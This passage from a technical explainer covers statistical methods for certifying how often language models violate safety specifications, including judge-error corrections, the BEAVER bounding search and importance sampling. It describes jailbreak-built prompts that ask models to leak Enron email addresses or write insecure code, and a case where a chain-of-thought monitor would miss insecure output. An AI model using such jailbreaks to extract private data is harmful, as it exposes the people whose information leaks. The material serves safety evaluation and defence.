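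*Lumos* calls this a critical safety failure, but in the published example the model is overly cautious, declining a turn because of poor visibility. The braking test produced more alarming errors, such as Llava overlooking a barrier directly ahead and answering that the road was clear. Both models did better on the braking test in rain than in clear weather, so the effect of rain depends on what the model is asked.

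Lumos can also replace the single verdict per prompt with sound bounds on the per-prompt rate, which its authors do for a privacy test.

### Why the prompt distribution carries most of the meaning

The right-turn test shows how much a certificate depends on its prompts. The correct answer is always "yes", so a model that says "yes" to everything would score 100%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval would still be valid. If the distribution included blocked turns, that model would get them wrong and score lower.

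Each row of the table in C3LLM keeps the model, the judge and the harmful goals fixed and changes only the rule for choosing questions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median lower bound is 2.8% under the random scheme and 19.5% under the adaptive one. Llama's bound is more than four times as high as gpt-oss's under random questions with jailbreaks, but only about a quarter higher under the adaptive scheme. DeepSeek-R1 looks worse than Mistral Large in one column and slightly better in another. A model's rate of catastrophic conversations is therefore defined only relative to a particular distribution.

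The nine billion sequences also all come from 100 questions per goal, written by three particular language models, so the random sampling covers less than their number might suggest. Wang and colleagues varied the number of questions from 50 to 150 and found only modest changes, which is some reassurance. But the distribution doesn't cover a human attacker with a new idea, or an attacker who searches for the worst conversation and then repeats it.

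A certificate is most useful when its prompt distribution matches the decision it will inform. A random sample of real traffic supports claims about ordinary use. With adversarial prompts, a high lower bound on the probability of failure is informative because it demonstrates a weakness, even if few users would write such prompts. A low upper bound is harder to interpret, because the prompts may just have been weak.

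### What breaks the interval

**Dependent samples.** Suppose a tester has 30 prompts, samples ten answers to each and finds no violations. Treating these as 300 independent samples gives an upper limit of 1%. But some models either always or never violate on a given prompt, like model B in the first section, and then ten answers carry no more information than one. Thirty clean prompts support only a limit of 9.5%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of samples is

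$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two answers to the same prompt. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, 300 answers are worth about 158.

The simplest remedy is to draw a new prompt for every answer. If prompts are scarce, the tester can use a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole prompts with all their answers, recomputes the rate each time and takes the interval from the spread of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this to comparisons between reviews of 82 scientific papers. Reviews of the same paper are related, so it redraws whole papers 10,000 times. The bootstrap fails when the sample has no violations, because every redrawn sample has none either. The tester can then count the prompts with at least one violation and apply Clopper-Pearson to that count.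 The share of such prompts is never smaller than the average violation rate, so an upper limit on the share is also an upper limit on the rate.

**Stopping when the result looks good.** A run of 299 clean samples supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence if the tester chose the number 299 in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until 299 clean answers come in a row will eventually get them, after about 1,900 answers on average if the true rate is exactly 1%. The tester can avoid this problem by fixing the sample size beforehand and reporting every sample. To look at interim results, the tester can divide the 5% error among the planned looks. With ten looks, each gets 0.5%, and the limit for a clean sample rises from $3/n$ to $5.3/n$. Another option is a confidence sequence, which holds at every sample size at once but is wider.

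If a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses can be as high as 64% even when the tests are independent. The version with the best result is also the most likely to have been lucky. Wang and colleagues computed 1,632 intervals for their main results, so about 80 could miss by chance. Dividing the 5% by 1,632 gives 95% confidence that all the intervals hold at once, but it raises the upper limit for 50 clean conversations from 7.1% to about 20%. A developer who only wants to certify the best version can avoid this correction by choosing it on one set of samples and computing the interval from a fresh set.

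A violation rate measured in testing may not hold when the model is used differently. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A partial remedy is to test each kind of prompt separately and report a rate for each. If a model has a violation rate of 0.1% on ordinary prompts and 20% on adversarial ones, its overall rate is about 0.3% when 1% of prompts are adversarial and about 2.1% when 10% are. Anyone can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of prompts changes, but this doesn't help with kinds of prompt that nobody tested.

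If a developer retrains the model after finding a violation, the clean samples from the old model no longer count towards the new model's certificate. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, where a repair can introduce new faults.

### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far takes the judge's verdicts as true. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, and let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, the share of compliant answers that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both groups, so the observed rate $q$ is

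$$q = s v + f(1-v).$$

Suppose the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. A million answers then contain 100 violations, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 compliant answers. The observed rate is 10,089 in a million, or about 1%, which is roughly a hundred times the true rate. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers is a real violation. More samples don't correct the error, because the confidence interval narrows around 1% instead of the true rate of 0.01%.

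The formula implies that $v \le q/s$ whatever the false-alarm rate is, so false alarms can make an upper bound too cautious but never wrong, while missed violations can make it wrong. Lower bounds have the opposite weakness, since false alarms can push them above the true rate. This matters for C3LLM, whose headline results are lower bounds without any correction for judge error. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently of one another, it would flag almost 10% of harmless five-answer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72% would then fall only to about 69%, but Claude Sonnet 4's lower bound of 2.8% under the random scheme would fall to zero.

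If $s$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $q - f = (s-f)v$, so

$$v = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

In practice, testers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled answers, and when violations are rare, a tiny error in $f$ spoils the result. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, an estimate of 0.9% makes the corrected rate twelve times too high, and an estimate of 1.1% makes it negative. Humans would have to label about five million compliant answers to bring the standard error of $f$ down to half of the signal in this example.

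Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. In the example, they would read about 10,000 flagged answers per million and throw out the false alarms. The confirmed flags then occur at a rate of $sv$, and dividing by the sensitivity gives $v$. If there are no confirmed flags in $n$ answers and the sensitivity really is 90%, the upper limit is about $3.3/n$. This limit depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because doing so takes a collection of real violations. Those are scarce by assumption, and violations written by testers may be easier to spot than natural ones.

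### Intervals that include judge error

Reports of model evaluations often give the judge's raw score with no interval at all. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to change this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. Its raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more are. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction and compute an interval from the approximate variance of the result:

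$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-v)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + v^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled compliant and violating answers. The first term shrinks as the judge evaluates more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. When violations are rare, $v^2$ is close to zero and nearly all of the label error comes from the false-alarm rate, so most labels should go to compliant answers. Lee and colleagues choose the split automatically, using a pilot of, for example, ten labels of each type.

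This interval is an approximation that improves with larger samples. A cruder method avoids the approximation by combining two Clopper-Pearson limits. Suppose a judge flags 101 of 10,000 answers and catches 90 of 100 known violations. With 97.5% confidence each, the flag rate is at most 1.23% and the sensitivity is at least 82%. Dividing the first limit by the second gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. This bound is valid, but it is far above the true rate if most of the flags are false alarms.

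*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold rather than the observed rate. To test whether the true violation rate is below $\alpha$, it compares the flag rate with $f + (s-f)\alpha$, using estimates of $s$ and $f$ from a small labelled set. For the judge in the example, a threshold of 1% becomes 1.89%. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1.0089%, which the tester would have to distinguish from the 1% flag rate of a perfect model.

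Small label sets can produce impossible estimates even at ordinary rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the paper estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The judge's overall error rate varied from 2.3% for films to 21.8% for Amazon products, so labels from one catalogue would have been a poor guide to the other.

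*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combines the correction with its cluster bootstrap. Its judge, GPT-5.4, correctly matched 61 of 70 pairs of similar review comments and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples the papers and redraws both error rates from their binomial distributions, so the result accounts for uncertainty about both the papers and the judge. The procedure still assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, which were not in the labelled set.

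*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when that kind of assumption fails. The correction divides by $s-f$, so a judge that is barely better than chance magnifies every error. On biology questions, one judge had an $s-f$ of about 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for another's. Although using one model's labels to correct both models' scores saves work, in the biology test it favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations with large differences between the models, the shared correction was worse than none. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model and reporting $s-f$ for each.

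He also compares the correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat v = \hat v_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{all}} - \hat q_{\text{labelled}})$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and labelled samples. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to make the variance small, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was weak. However, the labelled answers have to be representative of the large sample. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this family can be biased if, for instance, the labelled set contains extra violations, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. With a useless judge,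 $\lambda$ should be close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The $3/n$ rule then applies to those labels, and people would have to read about three million answers to support a claim of less than one violation in a million.

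## Bounds on one prompt's full output distribution: BEAVER

BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes sound bounds on the per-prompt rate $r(x)$ of an open-weight model without drawing any answers at random. It uses the exact probabilities that the model computes for its answers, which a tester who only samples and counts answers doesn't use.

### The answer tree and the search

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty text, and each node has one branch for every token in the vocabulary. A node whose text ends in the end token is a complete answer, and all other nodes are partial answers. The probability $\mu_x(s)$ of a node $s$ is the product of the token probabilities along the path from the root to $s$. For a partial answer $s$, this is the probability that the model's answer begins with $s$.

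BEAVER starts with the root as its only leaf and repeats three steps:

1. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If the leaf is a partial answer, run one forward pass and replace the leaf with its children, one for each possible next token. If it is a complete answer, run the checker on it, which takes no forward pass.
3. Update the bounds.

The search ends when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

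Let $S$ be the complete answers that have passed the check, $V$ the ones that have failed it, and $U$ the unresolved leaves. The lower and upper bounds on the rate of meeting the specification are

$$r_L = \sum_{s \in S} \mu_x(s), \qquad r_U = r_L + \sum_{s \in U} \mu_x(s) = 1 - \sum_{s \in V} \mu_x(s).$$

Every possible answer is in $S$, in $V$ or below exactly one leaf in $U$, and the probabilities of the answers below a leaf add up to the leaf's probability. So $r_L$ counts only answers that meet the specification, $r_U$ leaves out only answers that violate it, and the true rate lies between them.

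This holds after every step, so a user can stop the search at any time and keep the current bounds. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children without changing either bound, and checking an answer tightens one of them.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the list of leaves would soon become unmanageable. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 children per node, chosen from the most likely tokens that make up 99% of the probability, and at most 10,000 unresolved leaves in total. It adds the probability of the answers it discards to $r_U$, as if they all met the specification. The bounds stay sound, but the gap between them cannot shrink below the discarded probability.

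Some violations are permanent. For example, an answer that contains a leaked address will still contain it however the text continues. For such violations, BEAVER can run the checker on a partial answer and, if it finds one, remove the whole branch at once.

### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "a", "b" and an end token, and an answer violates the specification if it contains "bb". The tolerance is 0.08. The table gives the probability of each whole path, so "aa" has probability 0.12 because the model starts with "a" 60% of the time and writes another "a" 20% of those times.

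| Step | Leaf and its probability | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty text, 1.00 | Expands it: a 0.60, b 0.30, end at once 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a, 0.60 | Expands it: end 0.42, aa 0.12, ab 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Complete answer "a", 0.42 | Checks it: passes | 0.42 | 1 |
| 4 | b, 0.30 | Expands it: end 0.15, bb 0.12, ba 0.03. Removes bb | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Complete answer "b", 0.15 | Checks it: passes | 0.57 | 0.88 |
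| 6 | aa, 0.12 | Expands it: end 0.09, aaa 0.02, aab 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 7 | Complete empty answer, 0.10 | Checks it: passes | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 8 | Complete answer "aa", 0.09 | Checks it: passes | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The search stops here because the most likely unresolved leaf, ab, has a probability of only 0.06. After four forward passes, BEAVER has proved that the model meets the specification between 76% and 88% of the time. The gap of 0.12 is the combined probability of the four unresolved leaves.

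### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the likeliest leaf is optimal in one sense. Among methods that start from the root and expand one partial answer per forward pass, none can make the likeliest unexpanded partial answer less likely than BEAVER does after the same number of passes. So none can reach the tolerance in fewer passes.

The proof relies on a text never being more likely than its beginning. After $k$ passes, any method has missed at least one of the $k+1$ most likely partial answers. Either that partial answer or some beginning of it, which is at least as likely, is still waiting to be expanded. BEAVER expands the $k$ most likely, so it leaves the least unexpanded. The number of passes a prompt needs is therefore the number of partial answers with a probability above $\epsilon$. In the toy example there are five: the empty text,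 a, b, aa and bb. BEAVER needed only four passes because of the early check, which removed bb. The theorem doesn't account for this check.

The theorem is about the largest unresolved leaf, but a user cares about the gap between the bounds, which is the total probability of all unresolved leaves. Suppose two leaves remain, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The first would split into thousands of unlikely continuations, and the second is certain to end at the next token. BEAVER expands the first because it is larger, which doesn't shrink the gap. Expanding the second would have shrunk it by 0.2 after one pass and a check.

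The theorem also does not guarantee the most verdicts. Wadhwa and colleagues tried another rule that favours branches close to violations already found. On a set of 300 coding prompts, that rule proved 73 safe for one model, compared with 54 for BEAVER's usual rule, but it used 30% more forward passes. Even the optimal number of passes can be large. For answers of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the only general limit is 32,000 passes per prompt.

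### From prefix-closed constraints to any checker

In the narrower first version of BEAVER, from December 2025, Wadhwa and colleagues required the constraint to be prefix-closed, meaning that if an answer meets it, every beginning of that answer does too. "Contains no leaked address" has this property, but "ends with a source" doesn't, because the first half of a good answer has no source yet.

BEAVER already included a workaround for some other constraints. On 100 maths problems with symbols in place of numbers, it checked each formula's grammar during generation and its correctness only at the end. After an average of 25 forward passes per problem, the bounds put Qwen3-4B's average rate of correct answers between 34.3% and 35.6%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was between 43.5% and 45.4%, so it was provably better on these problems.

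In the November 2026 version of BEAVER, the checker runs on complete answers, and any checker works if it always gives the same definite verdict on the same answer. Checking partial answers is now optional, as a shortcut for catching violations that no continuation can undo.

### Experiments on privacy, code and toxicity

The November 2026 experiments cover three tasks with 300 prompts each, and five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Every prompt is adversarial and starts with a jailbreak, such as a claim that the model is restoring a corrupted database.

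In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people with their email addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. The names come from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. An answer violates the specification if it contains any of 3,294 known Enron addresses, so copying one of the five addresses in the prompt may also count as a leak. Answers are limited to 16 tokens.

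In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file cut off just before a line known to be insecure, and a detector then looks for insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence that invites abuse. An answer fails if the Detoxify classifier gives any prefix of it a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Later text therefore can't undo a violation, but the rule also fails sentences that look toxic only partway through. Answers in both tasks can be up to 32 tokens long.

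BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound on the share of answers that meet the specification is below 0.9, which proves that more than 10% of answers violate it. It certifies a prompt as safe if the lower bound is above 0.9, and otherwise leaves the prompt undecided. The table gives the number of prompts certified as risky, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the share of such prompts in the whole prompt distribution.

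| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2–56.8%) | 103 (29.0–40.0%) | 54 (13.8–22.8%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6–54.1%) | 117 (33.4–44.8%) | 281 (90.3–96.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2–59.7%) | 120 (34.4–45.8%) | 262 (83.0–90.9%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5–58.1%) | 97 (27.1–37.9%) | 93 (25.8–36.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5–56.1%) | 155 (45.9–57.4%) | 279 (89.5–95.6%) |

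The models are almost equal on privacy but very different on toxicity, and model size is a poor predictor of risk. The largest model has the largest number of risky coding prompts, and the smallest has the fewest risky toxicity prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues also built a sampling verifier that gives sound bounds. It draws complete answers at random, checks each new one, and adds its exact probability to the total for answers that pass or the total for answers that fail. BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier on the code task and 7.6 times as many on toxicity. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 93 prompts risky, while the sampling verifier certified 4 and used about four times as many forward passes.

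Part of the difference comes from repeats, since a sampler keeps drawing the same likely answers and has to generate every token again. The early check probably accounts for much of the rest. When a partial answer turns toxic, BEAVER removes all of its continuations at once, while the sampling verifier removes only the one answer it has drawn. In the privacy task, where both methods check only complete answers, their counts of risky prompts differed by at most one, but the sampler still needed 13 times as many passes.

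Verification was fairly quick. The figures below are averages over the five models, on one H100 graphics processor, or two for the 70B model.

| Task | Forward passes per prompt | Time for one prompt, with 32 running at once | Total time divided by number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 19 | 3.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Secure code | 1,139 | 133 s | 4.7 s |
| Toxicity | 538 | 123 s | 4.2 s |

On toxicity, 73% of the time went to the Detoxify classifier, which has to judge every node in the tree.

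BEAVER compares less well with ordinary confidence bounds. The 1,139 passes for a coding prompt would be enough to sample about 35 answers of 32 tokens. If eight of them violated the specification, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is above 10%, and a prompt with a true rate of 40% would nearly always produce at least eight violations. If none did, the tester could conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%. BEAVER left 143 of the 300 coding prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B, and plain sampling could probably settle many of those. Unlike BEAVER's verdicts, however, each verdict from sampling would have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which could mean about 15 errors in 300 prompts.

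### From single prompts to a prompt distribution

To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues defined a prompt distribution for each task by combining a set of requests with a set of jailbreaks. Each jailbreak starts from a short paragraph that makes the request look legitimate. After each sentence, a program inserts each of 20 or 32 extra instructions, such as "Do not redact the email address", with a probability of 5%. This produces 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity, all equally likely.

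The researchers drew 300 prompts from each distribution, ran BEAVER on every one and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula to the number certified risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER certified 155 prompts as risky, so with 95% confidence at least 45.9% of the distribution consists of prompts with a violation rate above 10%. A single answer per prompt can't support this claim, because it wouldn't distinguish model A from model B in the first section.

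Only the lower ends of these intervals bound the true share of risky prompts. The upper ends bound the share that BEAVER would certify as risky, and the true share may be higher because some of the undecided prompts may also be risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER certified 103 of the 300 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, so the true number of risky prompts could be from 103 to 246.

These distributions are small enough to verify in full. At 4.7 seconds per prompt, verifying all 4,096 coding prompts would take less than six hours, and no confidence interval would be necessary. The statistical step becomes important when the jailbreaks can combine in billions of ways. Neither approach covers requests outside the list, which has only 32 requests for the code task.

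The average rate calls for a different formula, because each prompt then contributes a pair of bounds instead of a yes or no. *Lumos* handles this in a privacy test with Enron addresses. It takes ten base prompts, puts 50 random jailbreaks in front of each, and runs BEAVER on all of them. It then averages the bounds and widens the result by a margin from a formula called the empirical Bernstein bound. For $n$ values between 0 and 1 with sample variance $V$, the margin is

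$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. *Lumos* allows 2.5% for each side.

Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address, averaged over the ten base prompts. The certified chance of a leak is 79% for three of them and zero for the other seven. The 79% is below 100% mostly because of the sample size. For those three prompts, BEAVER's bounds put the leak rate at practically 100% for all 50 jailbreaks, so the variance is zero, but the second term of the margin is still 21 percentage points when $n = 50$. Reducing it to five points would take about 205 jailbreak prompts. The certified 24% was exactly the same without the jailbreaks, so it isn't evidence that they made Qwen leak more. For Llama-3.2-3B, the certified chance was about 10% with jailbreaks and zero without.

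*Lumos* also sampled one answer per prompt and found that both models kept the addresses private 94% to 99% of the time. It attributes the difference from BEAVER's results to decoding settings, since the sampled answers came from the models' default settings and BEAVER covers all possible answers. That explanation seems incomplete, because a sharper setting should hardly ever prevent a leak that is practically certain under the full distribution. The two tests probably differed in some other way too.

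### Testing whether answers follow the written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this chain is usually far too long for a tree search. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled chains at random and used BEAVER only for the short answer after each one. The resulting bounds are sound for each sampled chain, but any claim about all chains is statistical.

They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. A toxicity chain counted as safe if it ended in a decision to refuse, and a coding chain counted as safe if the last code it drafted passed the detector. The last column of the table shows how often a safe chain led to an answer distribution that BEAVER certified as risky.

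| Model | Task | Safe chains, out of 500 | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

The models rarely produced toxic text after deciding to refuse. The results for code look much worse, but in the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the drafted code stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then included. The model hadn't contradicted its plan in these cases, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought would still miss the insecure line.

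The verdict also depends heavily on which chain the model writes. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so bounds for a single chain are a poor guide to the prompt as a whole.

### Lower bounds on rare harm

BEAVER searches for likely answers, whether good or bad. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful ones, using signals from inside the model to choose branches that seem likely to turn harmful. If the signals are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, and the lower bound on the violation rate is weaker but still valid.

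They tested four harmful requests at ten decoding settings each, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. Random sampling found no harmful answers at any setting, so its confidence intervals started at zero and had upper ends between 4% and 28%. The guided search found harmful answers at all but two settings, with lower bounds from about $4 \times 10^{-34}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$.

A lower bound of $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ means a service that receives the same prompt a million times should expect at least one harmful answer. A lower bound of $4 \times 10^{-34}$ proves that the model can give a harmful answer, but at that rate, a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would not be enough to expect one. The true rate could be far higher in either case.

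Comparing two of these bounds is therefore risky. For one request, the bound was about 70 times lower at temperature 1.0 than at 0.4. The model's answers are more varied at 1.0, so a search with a fixed budget may cover a smaller share of the harmful ones. The difference in the bounds doesn't show that the model is safer at the higher temperature.

Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this method themselves and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with a budget matched to BEAVER's number of forward passes.

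| Task | Model | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Secure code | Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity | Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity | Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

The guided search also can't certify any prompt as safe. But this comparison is about violation rates above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much lower rates. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would normally stop long before it reached an answer with a probability of one in a million.

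### Where the bounds become weak

A prompt that BEAVER certifies as "safe" may still produce a violation almost one time in ten, which would be unacceptable for most serious harms. The current settings make a stricter threshold hard to reach. To prove a violation rate below 1 in 1,000, BEAVER would have to resolve more than 99.9% of the probability, but on the code task it discards an average of 2.4% before checking anything.

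Many prompts also remain unresolved because their bounds are far apart. The following results are for Qwen3-4B, with a budget large enough for every prompt to reach the tolerance.

| Task | Tolerance | Average gap | Open prompts, out of 300 | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 0.39 | 176 | 219 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 0.25 | 143 | 1,161 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 99 | 6,126 |
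| Toxicity | 0.01 | 0.27 | 118 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 0.22 | 103 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 95 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many passes and, on toxicity, narrows the gap by less than five percentage points. If that trend continued, a gap below 0.1 would take nearly two more reductions and about 200,000 passes per prompt. Part of the problem is that a model can word a refusal in countless ways, each with a tiny probability, so BEAVER may fail to certify a prompt that the model almost always refuses. In the reasoning test, 301 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them.

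The gaps in the table are for temperature 1, and sharper decoding narrows them considerably. At temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, the average gap for Qwen3-4B on code fell from 0.25 to 0.01. Only nine prompts remained unresolved, and the search took about a quarter as many passes. The number of prompts certified risky barely changed, from 103 to 102. A developer who always uses one setting can verify that setting directly, but the result doesn't cover users who change it.

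Long answers are a more basic obstacle. Suppose a model always writes at least 100 tokens and gives the most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step. After 66 tokens, even the most likely text has a probability below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop before completing any answer, and its bounds would still be 0 and 1 unless it had already found violations. The experiments limit answers to 16 or 32 tokens, which is enough for an email address or a line of code.

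If later tokens cannot undo a violation, a certificate that a prompt is risky also holds for answers longer than the 32-token limit. A certificate that a prompt is safe covers only the first 32 tokens. The limit matters little in the code task, where the insecure line should come first, but a chatbot can give a harmless introduction before it says anything dangerous.

BEAVER also needs the next-token probabilities after any partial answer it selects. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, but an outside auditor of a closed model depends on the developer to provide them. If an interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, BEAVER could in principle still compute sound bounds by adding the probability of the omitted tokens to the upper bound, though the gap between the bounds would be wider.

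Even with full access, the server can return slightly different probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, these differences changed the category of between three and six of the 300 prompts. The proof assumes the probabilities are exact, so the bounds are strictly sound only for the values returned in that run. A prompt close to the 10% threshold can be classified as risky on one serving system and open on another running the same model.

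## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to sample

If a service answers a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of violating the specification, it will produce one violation a day on average, and the chance of a week without any is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who samples 10,000 answers before release has only a 1% chance of seeing a violation. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean samples for each prompt. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate very low rates from far fewer samples.

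### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harmful behavior evaluators miss when they check only one answer per prompt. They gave five open, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model gave one greedy answer to every request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. A small trained judge scored the answers for harmfulness.

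| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more.

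The last column is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Some of the other models' requests may still have been counted by mistake.

### How importance sampling works

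*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a search for attacks can find a failure but doesn't estimate its probability. Importance sampling estimates that probability by drawing answers from a second model, called the proposal, that produces violations more often, and then correcting for the difference between the proposal and the original model.

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the original model and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer violates the specification and 0 otherwise. The violation rate $v$ on one prompt is the sum of $p(y)h(y)$ over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ changes nothing:

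$$v = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, in which each violation counts with the weight $p(y)/q(y)$. A tester can therefore draw $n$ answers from the proposal and compute

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions is exactly $v$. The only condition is that the proposal gives some probability to every violation the original model can produce. Computing the weights requires the probability of each drawn answer under both models.

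Suppose a model can give two types of harmful answer, A and B, to a prompt, and all answers of the same type have the same weight.

| Type of answer | Probability under the original model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, type A | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, type B | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.6 | not needed |

The true violation rate is 1 in 10,000. If 100 draws from the proposal contain 27 answers of type A and 12 of type B, the estimate is (27 × 0.0002 + 12 × 0.0004)/100, or 1.02 in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 draws to be as precise.

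The ideal proposal would produce only violations, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal $v$, so a single draw would give $v$ exactly. Building this proposal would require already knowing $v$, so in practice testers look for a model that approximates it.

### Savings, and the effect of rewording a request

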